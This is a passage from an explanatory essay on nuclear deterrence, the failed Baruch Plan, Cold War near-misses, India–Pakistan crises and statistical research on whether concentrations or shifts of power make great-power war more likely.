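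The American atomic monopoly achieved less politically than Washington had hoped. American officials expected Stalin to be more flexible at the London meeting of foreign ministers in September 1945, but he became more stubborn because he feared that any concession would look like weakness and invite more pressure. The Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe, Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and Soviet troops blockaded West Berlin a few months later. President Harry Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe as a warning, but the ones he sent couldn't carry atomic bombs.

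Holloway thinks the bomb made Stalin more cautious about fighting but also less willing to compromise. It also gave the United States the confidence to promise in 1949 that it would defend Western Europe. But the bomb didn't stop other countries from building their own. Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima.

### Why the United States did not attack first

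A government that expects to lose its lead can start a war while it is still stronger. Political scientists call this a preventive war.

Some Americans wanted a preventive war. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking the Soviet Union soon. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, suggested threatening it with war unless it accepted international control. Gentile (2000) explains in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* that airpower theorists favoured striking first for military reasons, because nobody had a complete defence against bombers and it therefore made sense to destroy them on the ground.

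*A "Wasting Asset"* (1989), by the historian Marc Trachtenberg, describes how officials in Washington watched their nuclear advantage shrink between 1949 and 1954 and discussed whether to force a confrontation before it was gone. Trachtenberg found that such ideas were more common there than people later remembered. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower wondered in a memorandum whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment. He ruled this out as official policy the next year.

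American leaders had practical as well as moral reasons not to attack the Soviet Union first. NSC 68, a secret policy paper of 1950, said that most Americans would find an unprovoked attack unacceptable. It added that bombing alone probably wouldn't make the Soviet government surrender, and that Soviet forces could respond by taking most of Europe and Asia. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home after 1945 and could not have occupied the Soviet Union. Intelligence officials also thought it would take the Soviets longer to build a bomb, and the first Soviet test came several years earlier than the CIA considered likely. In September 1950 the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, General Orvil Anderson, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week.

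To keep a monopoly on a weapon that others can learn to make, a government has to be willing to attack the countries that try. The United States wasn't, so its monopoly was bound to end. Its restraint probably saved millions of lives, although Truman might have decided differently if he'd had 500 bombs in 1947 instead of 13.

### The plan to give the bomb to an international authority

The American government briefly considered giving up its monopoly in another way. In early 1946 it asked a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, to work out how the world could control atomic energy. A panel of advisers led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, did most of the work, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of the ideas.

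The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, published in March 1946, rejected the idea of letting countries run their own nuclear plants under the watch of inspectors. A reactor that makes electricity can also make plutonium for bombs. Inspectors would have to prove that a legal plant had an illegal purpose, and a government could deceive them for years.

The report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would do all the dangerous work itself. The Authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium mines, own and run all uranium enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors, and be the only body to do research on atomic explosives. Under licence, countries could still have small research reactors and radioactive materials for medicine.

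Inspectors would then have a simpler job, because if only the Authority could operate a plutonium plant, any plant under national control would be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for. The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries. A government that seized the plants on its territory would alarm the other countries, which would still have plants on their own territory. The advisers hoped the offender would need a year or more to build bombs, which would give the others time to respond.

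Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch thought it needed penalties, and in New York on June 14, 1946, he proposed swift and certain punishment for violators. He also wanted to suspend the veto held by each of the Security Council's five permanent members. Otherwise, he said, a great power could break the agreement and then block its own punishment.

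Acheson and Lilienthal thought this was a mistake. If a great power started building bombs, the only serious punishment would be a war against it, and governments would decide whether to fight that war regardless of the voting rules. The Soviet Union, which was usually outvoted at the United Nations, considered the veto its main protection there.

The two sides also disagreed about the order of steps. Under Baruch's plan, the Authority would first survey the world's uranium and take control of mines and plants. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the system of control and punishment was working. Five days after Baruch presented his plan, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, and only then discuss how to verify compliance.

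Whichever side acted first would be exposed. If the Soviet Union opened its mines and laboratories first, it would have no bomb programme while the United States still had bombs, and Congress might then refuse to give them up. If the United States destroyed its bombs first, it would have to trust a secretive government not to build any. Even after both had complied, only American scientists would know from experience how to make a bomb. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides might prefer the bargain to an arms race or a war, but it fails because one side will later have the power and motive to break it.

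Weapons and Warfare calls the American offer generous in the circumstances, but says Moscow saw it as a way to obstruct the Soviet programme while leaving the Americans a chance to keep their own weapons. The United States didn't help its case by testing two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, during the talks. In August Congress passed a law restricting the sharing of atomic secrets, even with Britain.

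On December 25, 1946, Soviet physicists in Moscow started their first nuclear reactor. Five days later, the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission approved a version of Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had little effect, since the Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review, lists several explanations for the Baruch Plan's failure, including growing Cold War tension, governments' reluctance to give up sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Baruch's changes made agreement less likely, but the original report would probably have failed too, because Stalin had decided to build a bomb ten months before Baruch presented the plan, and no version of it allowed him to have one.

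A weaker kind of control did work later. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five countries keep their nuclear weapons for the time being, while the other members promised not to acquire any. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only once the two superpowers could each destroy the other and shared an interest in keeping nuclear weapons from everyone else.

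### When both sides can retaliate

Nuclear weapons don't make a country safe if an enemy can destroy them in a surprise attack. If a country keeps all 100 of its bombers at five airfields, an enemy could disarm it by hitting those airfields in one morning. In a crisis, the enemy would be tempted to strike first, and the country would be tempted to use its bombers before it lost them. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, warned in the 1950s that American bombers were vulnerable in roughly this way.

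A country has second-strike capability if its nuclear forces can survive an attack and still destroy the attacker. Submarines are especially useful for this because they are hard to find. The United States sent its first submarine with nuclear missiles on patrol in 1960, and the Soviet Union had a comparable fleet by about the end of the decade.

When both sides have this capability, neither gains much by striking first. A larger arsenal doesn't help much either. If 50 warheads would survive any attack and could destroy the attacker's main cities, it makes little difference whether the attacker has 1,000 warheads or 10,000. Neither superpower fully accepted this, and both kept seeking an advantage through more accurate missiles, missile defences and better submarine tracking.

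Second-strike capability is hard to credit with the whole of the long peace, because the Soviet Union couldn't rely on being able to retaliate against American cities until some time in the 1960s, when the peace had already lasted about fifteen years.

But a smaller threat may have been enough. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union followed. These weapons were hundreds of times more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb. In a 1954 letter to Eisenhower, quoted by Holloway, Winston Churchill wrote that four or five of them could kill several million people in London. Each side had to consider the chance that a few bombers would get through. Holloway concludes that by the mid-1950s the leaders of each nuclear state considered nuclear war unacceptable and knew that the others did too.

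### Peace at the top, war below

Fear of nuclear war might make smaller wars safer to fight. The political scientist Glenn Snyder described this possibility in 1965, and scholars now call it the stability–instability paradox. If neither side will ever start a nuclear war, each can fight limited wars or arm rebels without worrying that the other will respond with nuclear weapons.

The two superpowers avoided a general war during the Cold War, but catastrophic wars continued in other countries. The Korean War killed two or three million people by most estimates, and the Vietnam War probably killed more than a million. The Soviet Union's war in Afghanistan killed hundreds of thousands and perhaps over a million.

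It's harder to show that nuclear weapons encouraged these wars. Korea is a poor example because the Soviet Union had produced only enough plutonium for three bombs by the end of 1949, a few weeks before Stalin agreed to support a North Korean invasion. Holloway thinks the Communist victory in China mattered more to Stalin's decision. The United States had almost 300 bombs by then but couldn't find a good way to use them. Korea offered few suitable targets, bombing China would have widened the war, and America's allies strongly opposed using the bomb at all.

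The paradox also depends on how confident leaders are that a small war will stay small. If they're certain, they can fight one safely. If they think it might get out of control, the danger of nuclear war should discourage small wars too. Jervis emphasizes the second possibility, arguing that nobody could rule out a quick escalation from limited fighting to total destruction. He thinks this is why the superpowers compromised when they came close to war. In the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba. In return, President John F. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

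Nuclear weapons haven't always protected their owners from attack. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, when Israel almost certainly had them. Chinese and Soviet troops fought along their border in 1969, although both countries had nuclear weapons.

### Counting wars between nuclear states

In 2009 the political scientist Robert Rauchhaus tested both halves of the paradox statistically. He compared pairs of countries year by year and found that two nuclear-armed states were far less likely to fight a full-scale war than other pairs, but more likely to have crises and minor clashes. When only one side had nuclear weapons, war was more likely.

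Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller re-examined his work in 2015 and pointed out that his estimate implied that two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to go to war than a similar pair without nuclear weapons. A number that large suggests a problem with the method. If no pair of nuclear states in the data has ever fought a war, this kind of statistical model has no finite best estimate. The estimated effect keeps growing until the software stops at some enormous number.

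Bell and Miller used a method designed for this problem and found that two nuclear-armed states were not significantly more or less likely than other pairs of states to fight a war or a minor conflict. Pairs with only one nuclear-armed state had more minor conflicts, but not more wars.

The data can't settle the matter because the answer depends on how likely war would have been without the weapons. The United States, the Soviet Union (later Russia), Britain, France and China form ten pairs. Counting from the year the second member of each pair got the bomb, they went about 420 pair-years without a war by the end of 2000. If each pair had a 0.01 percent chance of war each year, as a typical pair of countries might, we'd expect 0.04 wars, so having none would be unsurprising. If each had a 1 percent chance, as a pair of rival great powers might, we'd expect about four wars, and the odds of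 having none would be only about 1.5 percent.

How impressive the record looks therefore depends on how dangerous these relationships would have been without nuclear weapons, and Mueller and Jervis disagree about that. Bell and Miller showed that Rauchhaus's result was much too strong, but not that nuclear weapons have no effect, because there are too few pairs of nuclear-armed states to detect even a fairly large effect.

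### How much was luck?

Deterrence can stop leaders from choosing nuclear war, but a war could still start because equipment fails or a frightened officer makes a mistake. Two incidents suggest how this could have happened.

On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships cornered the Soviet submarine B-59 near Cuba and dropped small explosive charges to make it surface. Their crews didn't know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine had lost contact with Moscow, its batteries were running down, and it was extremely hot inside. According to Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, the captain thought that war might already have started and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, another senior officer, helped calm him down, and the submarine surfaced.

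Some other Soviet submariners have questioned parts of Orlov's account, including how close the captain came to firing. Sinking an American ship wouldn't automatically have led to a world war. But Kennedy would have had to respond within hours to a nuclear attack on the US Navy, when many of his advisers already wanted to bomb Cuba.

The other incident happened on September 26, 1983, when Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had only minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. The system had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches. The false alarm came at a bad time, because the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier and relations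 with the United States were terrible.

Petrov couldn't launch anything himself. If he had reported an attack, his superiors could have waited for ground radar, which would have shown no missiles. So the world was probably several steps from war that night, and perhaps fewer during the B-59 incident.

These two incidents weaken the claim that deterrence made the Cold War safe. Both dangers came from the weapons themselves, and both arose when there were only two superpowers, each of which had spent enormous sums on controlling its forces. We can't estimate the yearly risk of an accidental war from the incidents, however. Someone who trusts the safeguards can say that they worked both times, while a sceptic can answer that they depended on who happened to be on duty.

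### Would more nuclear states be safer?

Waltz eventually put less weight on the number of great powers and more on their weapons. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), he preferred the word "spread" to "proliferation" because, by his count, only seven countries had acquired nuclear weapons in 35 years. Nine countries have them now.

Kenneth Waltz expected new nuclear states to behave much as the old ones had. A government that attacks a country without nuclear weapons may misjudge its chances, but it can't badly misjudge what a nuclear bomb would do to its capital. A small arsenal should be enough to deter an attack, because the attacker can never be sure of destroying every weapon. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?* sums up his view as "more may be better" and says he thought major war would be practically impossible in a world of many nuclear powers.

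The political scientist Scott Sagan took the opposite side from Waltz in a book they published together in 1995. Waltz wrote about each state as if it were a single careful person, while Sagan looked at the military organizations that handle the weapons. He thought officers tend to favour preventive war, as some American generals did around 1950, and to prefer attack to defence. They may also leave their weapons poorly protected and hide embarrassing accidents. In many countries elected leaders have little control over the army.

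More nuclear states mean more pairs that could fight. Two states form one pair and nine form 36, by Deutsch and Singer's arithmetic, although most of those pairs have no serious quarrel. A country that tries to build a bomb may also provoke an attack before it succeeds. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the Soviet Union considered striking China's nuclear sites in 1969.

India and Pakistan are the best test because they share a disputed border and had already fought major wars in 1947–48, 1965 and 1971. Both probably had usable nuclear weapons by about 1990, and both tested them in May 1998.

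| Crisis | What set it off | How far it went |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Pakistani troops crossed into Indian-held territory at Kargil | Weeks of fighting, probably with more than 1,000 soldiers dead |
| 2001–02 | Gunmen attacked India's parliament | Close to a million troops near the border for months, but no invasion |
| 2008 | Gunmen killed 166 people in Mumbai | No Indian military response |
| 2016 | Gunmen attacked an Indian army base at Uri | Indian raids into Pakistani-held Kashmir |
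| 2019 | A bomber killed 40 Indian police officers at Pulwama | Air strikes by both sides, the first Indian ones on undisputed Pakistani territory since 1971 |
| 2025 | Gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam | Four days of missile, drone and air strikes, including on major air bases |

Waltz's supporters can point out that none of these crises became a full-scale war. In 1999 the Indian government ordered its pilots not to cross the line dividing Kashmir, even though this made the fighting harder. In 2025 fewer than a hundred soldiers and civilians died on both sides combined, according to official figures, though India also claimed to have killed more than a hundred militants.

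Sagan's supporters can point to Kargil, where a few Pakistani generals planned the operation and may not have told their prime minister everything. They can also cite March 2022, when India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. It carried no warhead and Pakistan did not retaliate, but the same mistake during the fighting of 2025 could have been much more dangerous.

The crises have also become more violent since 2008, when India didn't strike. Each time India has hit targets deeper inside Pakistan without starting a nuclear war, its leaders have had more reason to think they can do it again. This is close to what the stability–instability paradox predicts. The next crisis may therefore begin with larger attacks, and nobody knows at what point Pakistan would use a nuclear weapon.

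It is hard to say how many wars nuclear weapons have prevented between India and Pakistan. The two countries have not fought a war on the scale of 1971 since, but for nearly twenty of those years, probably neither had a usable bomb.

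## What do five centuries of war data show?

Historians can explain the Concert of Europe, the Cold War or the crises between India and Pakistan in several ways, and no single case shows which explanation is right. Since the 1960s some political scientists have therefore compared many wars. They measure how unevenly the great powers shared power in each period, count the wars that followed, and check whether the two are correlated.

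### Concentrated power and war among the great powers

J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey published the best-known early study in 1972, *Capability Distribution, Uncertainty, and Major Power War, 1820–1965*. They calculated the concentration index for the major powers every five years and compared it with the amount of war in the next five years. They measured war in nation-months, so a war that three major powers fight for ten months counts as thirty nation-months.

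They found that more concentrated power went with more war in the nineteenth century and less in the twentieth. They thought uncertainty might explain the reversal. When power is evenly spread, governments find it harder to predict who would win a war, which may have made them cautious in the nineteenth century and reckless in the twentieth. That may be right, but data on steel production and troop numbers don't measure what governments were thinking.

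The sample is also small, with only 29 five-year periods between 1820 and 1965, 13 of them in the twentieth century. The two world wars account for most of the fighting in those 13. Wayman's *Bipolarity and War* finds that power was least concentrated around 1900 and just before the Second World War. The twentieth-century result therefore depends largely on two wars.

Wayman thought earlier researchers had mixed up two meanings of "bipolar". It can mean that two states hold most of the power, or that the great powers have formed two hostile alliances, and either can happen without the other. In the Second World War there were two alliances but several strong states. By the early 1970s the two superpowers still held most of the power in Europe, but the blocs around them had loosened. Between 1815 and 1965, his measures of the two kinds of bipolarity were nearly uncorrelated.

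Drawing on Waltz, he expected concentrated power to keep wars small. He also drew on Deutsch and Singer to predict that rigid alliances would make war more likely, partly because such alliances leave few neutral states to mediate.

The evidence on the size of wars supports him. The two strongest powers held less than half of all great-power capabilities in 34 percent of the period. About 27 percent of the major powers' wars began in those years, roughly what one would expect by chance. But three-quarters of those wars were large, including both world wars, while three-quarters of the wars that began in other years were small.

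The results for alliances also differ between the two centuries. When alliances loosened, less war followed in the twentieth century, as Wayman expected, but more followed in the nineteenth. He suggests that governments that saw a war coming may have left their alliances to keep their options open, in which case the danger of war caused the loosening. He lacked the data on hostility needed to test this.

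His test for concentrated power is also loose. He defines a bipolar system as one with two dominant and hostile powers, but in the data he only checks whether the top two powers hold more than half of the capabilities. About two-thirds of the years in the period meet this test, including close to eighty before 1945, all of which Monteiro classifies as multipolar.

Measures of alliances vary even more. Wayman compares his findings with those of Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, who counted clusters among all states and found more war in the twentieth century when there were more clusters. One cluster in 1960 consisted of Finland and Mongolia, and it added as many possible rivalries between clusters as NATO did. Wayman counted only the major powers and found that alliances were more rigid in the 1950s than at any time since Napoleon, though the 1950s were among the loosest decades by Bueno de Mesquita's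 measure.

### One leader, three powers, or something in between

William Thompson's *Polarity, the Long Cycle, and Global Power Warfare* (1986) classifies the years from 1494 to 1983 by how the leading states shared sea power. Thompson found the least war when one state was close to dominating the seas and the most when several states shared them.

This is the best statistical support for the idea that a dominant state keeps the peace, but the timing weakens it. In both Thompson's and Modelski's accounts, a state becomes dominant by winning a global war. Power is therefore most concentrated just after such a war, when exhaustion alone could keep the peace for a generation. Warship counts are also a poor measure of the balance between armies on land, where most of Europe's large wars were decided.

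Edward Mansfield's *The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War* (1992) found an inverted-U relationship between the concentration of power and war, with the most wars at middling levels of concentration. A balance of power may keep the peace when concentration is low, and one state's dominance may do so when it is high. In between, the strongest state may be tempted to attack while its rivals still think they can resist.

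The inverted U would explain why earlier researchers got contradictory results, since studies of opposite halves of the curve would find opposite trends. But a curve is easier to fit to a small sample than a straight line, because it has an extra number to adjust. Mansfield also found that the number of major powers and the inequality among them each affect war, and that the effect of one depends on the level of the other. A single score for concentration can't represent this. He was trying to explain how often wars begin, which is weak evidence about whether they become catastrophic.

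A system with three great powers may behave differently from one with five, although most researchers call both multipolar. According to one theory, three roughly equal powers, A, B and C, should be safe. If A attacked B, C would have to help B, because otherwise A would end up with twice C's resources. A knows this, so it doesn't attack.

Motin (2024) argues in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* that three is the most dangerous number of powers. Any two can destroy the third, which has no other possible ally, so each has to treat friendship between the other two as a threat to its existence. He illustrates the choice of allies with a system in which A has nine points of power, B six and C three. The winners divide the loser's points roughly in proportion to their own strength.

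| Alliance | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the war | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| A and B defeat C | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| A and C defeat B | 13 | 0 | 5 |
| B and C defeat A | 0 | 12 | 6 |

B and C each do best by joining the other against A, so the two weaker powers should ally against the strongest.

Motin found no clear example in modern history, so he uses the kingdoms that succeeded Alexander the Great in the eastern Mediterranean, the Three Kingdoms of third-century China, and sixth-century China. These cases have little in common except the number of powers, so he thinks that number probably causes any pattern they share.

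Three cases are still very few, and the choice of cases matters. Some scholars treat the later Cold War as a three-power system, with China as the third power. Motin leaves it out because China had no secure second-strike capability. Including it would add a three-power system that avoided a general war. Another scholar counts the years before and during the Second World War, with Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States as the three powers. Including those years would add a three-power system that fought a general war. Motin also assumes that states seek as much power as they can get, which fits ancient conquerors better than most governments today.

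After nearly four decades of this research, Lee Ray and Bentley (2010) concluded in *Power Concentration and Interstate Conflict* that results for the concentration index were inconsistent and that the theories connecting it to conflict tended to be implausible or illogical. They did not blame the index itself, which a book published shortly before had called the single most potent predictor of conflict between states.

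### Do equally strong countries fight more?

Many researchers now study pairs of countries instead of the whole system, because pairs provide far more observations. In a given year, a world of 100 countries has one distribution of power but 4,950 pairs. For each pair, researchers record how equal the two countries are in power and whether they have a conflict that year.

Many of these studies find more conflict between countries of similar strength, as Moul expected of the European powers. Lemke (2002) found that war was also more likely between about equally strong countries in Africa, the Far East, the Middle East and South America, and more likely when a country was dissatisfied with the status quo. The size of the effect varied by region, which he thought was probably due to differences in economic development.

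The number of pairs makes this evidence look stronger than it is. If two alliances of five states go to war, the data contain 25 new pairs at war from a single outbreak. Pairs of neighbours also have a lot in common besides their relative strength.

Gibler (2017) argues in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict* that this second problem explains the whole pattern. New states tend to appear in groups, for example when an empire breaks up. Neighbours that become independent at about the same time start out with similar populations, economies and armies, and the gaps between them change little afterwards. They may also have borders they have not yet agreed on. Those disputed borders could cause the fighting, and the neighbours' equal strength would then be a coincidence.

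A made-up example shows how this can mislead a researcher. Suppose one region has 100 pairs of new states, 90 of them about equal in power, and every pair has a 2 percent chance of conflict each year. Another region has 100 pairs of old states with settled borders, only 30 of them about equal, and every pair has a 0.5 percent chance. Equality makes no difference within either region. But when a researcher combines the regions, the equal pairs have a conflict rate of 1.6 percent and the unequal pairs have a rate of 0.7 percent.

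Gibler controlled for the conditions in which states were formed in several ways, and each by itself removed the statistical relationship between equal strength and the start of militarized disputes from 1816 to 2001. He found no relationship at all between equal strength and war. He credits a colleague with the point that most wars are between unequal states or coalitions.

His result is hard to dismiss, but if relative strength hardly changes after states are formed, there is little variation from which to detect its separate effect. His sample also consists mostly of ordinary pairs of countries. Equal strength could still matter between a few great powers, which are too rare to affect an average over thousands of pairs.

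It is also hard to tell which pairs are equal. Researchers usually use the capability ratio, which is one country's score on the composite index divided by the total for both. *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel 2019) reports a simple test of whether this ratio predicts how disputes end. Kenkel and Carroll call the ratio "barely better than random guessing" in the summary published with their data.

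A score built with machine learning from the same underlying figures predicted dispute outcomes about ten times as well as the standard ratio. Adding the figures up with equal weights therefore discards much of the useful information in them. Many disputes end without a clear winner, which makes them hard to predict from strength alone. Still, if the standard ratio is a poor guide to who would prevail, two countries that are equal by that ratio may not have looked equal to their own governments.

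The results also depend on which countries a dataset includes. Wimmer and Min's *From Empire to Nation-State* points out that most statistical work on war covers only independent nation-states. The Correlates of War Project doesn't count China as a member of the state system until 1860, so its list of wars between states leaves out the First Opium War. The Taiping Rebellion isn't on that list either, because it was a civil war. A researcher who uses only this list could conclude that some distribution of power was peaceful while tens of millions of people were dying in wars the list omits.

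### Why a few wars dominate the totals

In the 1940s the British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson noticed that wars vary in size far more than most things do. The deadliest war of a century can kill a thousand times as many people as a typical one. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve.

Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, estimated how heavy the tail is in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018). He used 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003, again from the Correlates of War Project. For wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, the chance that a war reaches a given size falls roughly in proportion to that size raised to the power 0.53:

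**Chance of at least x deaths ∝ 1 ÷ x^0.53**

The chance that a war kills at least a given number of soldiers falls by a factor of only about 3.4 when that number is ten times larger. Out of 100 wars that kill at least 10,000 soldiers, we would expect about 30 to kill at least 100,000, nine to kill at least a million, and two or three to kill at least ten million.

Wars ten times as deadly are only 3.4 times as rare, so the largest wars contribute most of the deaths. The average death toll is therefore nearly useless, because it stays low in a sample of ordinary wars and multiplies once a giant war is included. If this ratio held for wars of every size, the average would be infinite. The ratio must stop holding at some size, since a war can't kill more people than are alive.

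Heavy tails also mean that a quiet half-century may be only the usual gap between very rare events.

### Is the peace since 1945 a real change?

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 conflicts involving at least one government in 2024, the most in any year since its records began in 1946. A conflict needs only 25 battle deaths in a year to be included, and most of these were inside countries. Eleven counted as wars because they caused at least 1,000 battle deaths. All organized violence killed almost 160,000 people that year, or about 2 per 100,000 people worldwide. In the Second World War, soldiers' deaths alone exceeded 100 per 100,000 people a year.

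Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* that war has declined. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb disagreed in *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts* (2016). They collected more than 500 conflicts from the past two thousand years, each with at least 3,000 deaths, and adjusted the death tolls for world population growth. They found no trend in the timing of large conflicts, and the time since the last one didn't help predict the next. Conflicts that killed the equivalent of ten million people in today's population came more than a century apart on average, so seven decades without one proved little about whether war had declined.

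Ancient death tolls are often guesses, as the figures for the An Lushan rebellion show. Cirillo and Taleb repeated their analysis with different values drawn from the range of published estimates and got similar results. This check protects against random errors better than against chroniclers who exaggerated nearly everything. Scaling an uncertain ancient death toll to the modern population also turns it into an enormous one.

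Clauset's data are more reliable but cover less time. He built models in which wars start at a constant average rate and their sizes always come from the same distribution. He then checked how often these models produced a history like the real one, with the violent years from 1914 to 1945 followed by a long calm. They did so often enough that chance could explain both the violence and the calm. He estimated that the calm would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it counted as a statistically significant trend.

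The evidence for a change after 1945 depends heavily on the rate of large wars one assumes. By Clauset's count, 19 of the largest quarter of wars began between 1823 and 1939, and five began between 1940 and 2003. At the earlier rate, we would expect about ten in the later period, and the chance of five or fewer would be about 5 percent. At the average rate for the whole period, we would expect between eight and nine, and the chance of five or fewer would be about 15 percent. Some researchers would consider a 5 percent chance evidence of a change, but few would consider 15 percent enough.

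In *Statistical Sightings of Better Angels* (2020), Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård did find a change in how deadly wars were. They analysed battle deaths in 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007, modelling wars of all sizes, whereas earlier researchers had concentrated on the largest. The most likely year for a shift in the distribution was 1950, after which wars tended to kill fewer soldiers.

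Their finding is compatible with Clauset's. Typical wars can get smaller while the risk of a giant one stays the same, and the data contain far more information about typical wars than about giant ones. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal has pointed out that battlefield medicine now saves many soldiers who would once have died of their wounds. Some of the fall in battle deaths may therefore reflect better surgery and faster evacuation rather than less intense fighting.

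In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller measured how often countries use force when they have the opportunity. A country can't easily attack a small state on another continent, so he counted only pairs that were close enough or powerful enough to fight. By this measure, conflict between states became more common over most of the two centuries before the end of the Cold War, and then fell sharply. He found no general decline in how deadly wars were once they began.

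Braumoeller thought the kind of international order mattered more than any steady trend toward peace. Some orders, such as the early Concert of Europe, kept conflict low among their members, though conflict between rival orders could be intense. His figures include minor uses of force, so they may reflect how often countries clash more than the risk of a world war.

### Eighty-one years without a general war

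The reasoning behind these tests is easier to see in a small calculation. Levy's list of general wars since 1495 has ten entries, from the Dutch and English wars against Spain in the late sixteenth century to the Second World War. That's about ten in five centuries, or a 2 percent chance a year. If the risk had stayed constant, we would expect 81 × 0.02 = 1.62 general wars in the 81 years from 1945 to 2026. When events happen independently at a constant rate, the chance of having none is the number e (about 2.718) raised to minus the expected number:

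**e^(−1.62) ≈ 0.20, or about 20 percent**

Even if nothing had changed in 1945, a peace this long would have had about a one in five chance of occurring. This estimate depends on which wars one counts and over what period.

| Wars used to set the rate | Yearly risk | Chance of none in 81 years |
|---|---|---|
| Ten in 500 years | 2.0% | 20% |
| The same ten in the 450 years to 1945 | 2.2% | 17% |
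| Three from 1790 to 1945 (the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars) | 1.9% | 21% |
| Modelski's five global wars in 500 years | 1.0% | 44% |

Ten wars are also too few to estimate the yearly risk precisely. A true risk anywhere from about 1 percent to nearly 4 percent could easily have produced ten in 500 years. The chance of 81 years without such a war falls from about 46 percent at the lowest risk in that range to 5 percent at the highest.

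The 20 percent is the chance of 81 quiet years if the yearly risk stayed at 2 percent. The chance that the risk did stay there also depends on what else one believes. Suppose someone thought in 1945 that the yearly risk was equally likely to be 2 percent or to have fallen to 0.5 percent. At the lower risk, the chance of 81 quiet years is 67 percent, so after seeing them this person should be about 77 percent confident in the lower figure. The long peace is moderate evidence that the risk fell, and someone with good reasons to expect the old risk could still reasonably believe it persists. At 2 percent a year, the chance of unbroken peace would not fall to 5 percent until about 2095, after 150 years.

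Levy once estimated, in a figure quoted by Siverson and Ward, that given the experience of five centuries, the chance of no war among the great powers from 1945 to 1989 was about 0.5 percent. He counted every war between great powers, and these used to be far more common than general wars. But by Fearon's figures, such wars had already fallen to 0.04 a year in the century before 1914. At that rate, the chance of 44 years without one is about 17 percent. Most of the Cold War's apparent improbability in Levy's estimate therefore comes from a decline that began before nuclear weapons existed.

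Siverson and Ward went further and asked how often any two major powers had stayed at peace for 42 years, their figure for the length of the Cold War. They found 881 such stretches in 2,660 years of peace between pairs, and concluded that they weren't rare. One line of their data lists 40 such stretches for Britain and Japan in only ten years, but removing it barely changes the result. A more serious problem is that the stretches overlap. The single peace between Britain and France from 1816 to 1940 counts as 84 of them. Siverson and Ward reply that the relationship was often tense, with two arms races and coastal forts that Britain built because it feared a French invasion.

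Their other comparison, which counts months of war for each pair of major powers, is harder to rebut. Added up across all pairs, major powers were at war with each other for 6.5 of 1,476 years (0.4 percent) from 1816 to 1913, and for 8.25 of 628 years (1.3 percent) from 1947 to 1989. By this measure, the Cold War was about three times as warlike as the century before 1914. All 8.25 years come from the Korean War, so the Cold War rate falls to zero if China isn't counted as a major power at the time.

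Dividing the years since 1945 by the number of superpowers leaves even less evidence for each period. Even if the risk of general war were a constant 2 percent a year, the 44 years with two superpowers would have a 41 percent chance of passing without such a war, and the roughly 35 years since then would have a 50 percent chance. Both periods are too short for the absence of a general war to be strong evidence about whether two leading powers are safer than one.

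## Is it the distribution of power or a change in it that brings war?

People who favour one dominant power and those who favour a balance both ask how evenly states share power at a given moment. Statistical studies haven't shown which side is right, and as Wohlforth notes in *Hegemonic decline and hegemonic war revisited* (2014), most scholars long ago stopped looking for a simple link between the distribution of power and war. Perhaps both sides should have been measuring how states expect that distribution to change. A state with 60 percent of the power can be patient in a quarrel if it expects to keep that share, but if it expects to have 40 percent in ten years, it may want to settle the quarrel now, by force if necessary.

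### The challenger that catches up

The American political scientist A. F. K. Organski set out the first well-known theory of this kind, power transition theory, in *World Politics* (1958). He saw the international system as a hierarchy with one dominant country at the top. That country and its friends had written the rules and were satisfied with them. Countries that industrialized later grew strong under rules they had no part in writing, and some wanted to change them. A dissatisfied country much weaker than the leader has to put up with the rules, but war becomes a danger when it has nearly caught up and can hope to win.

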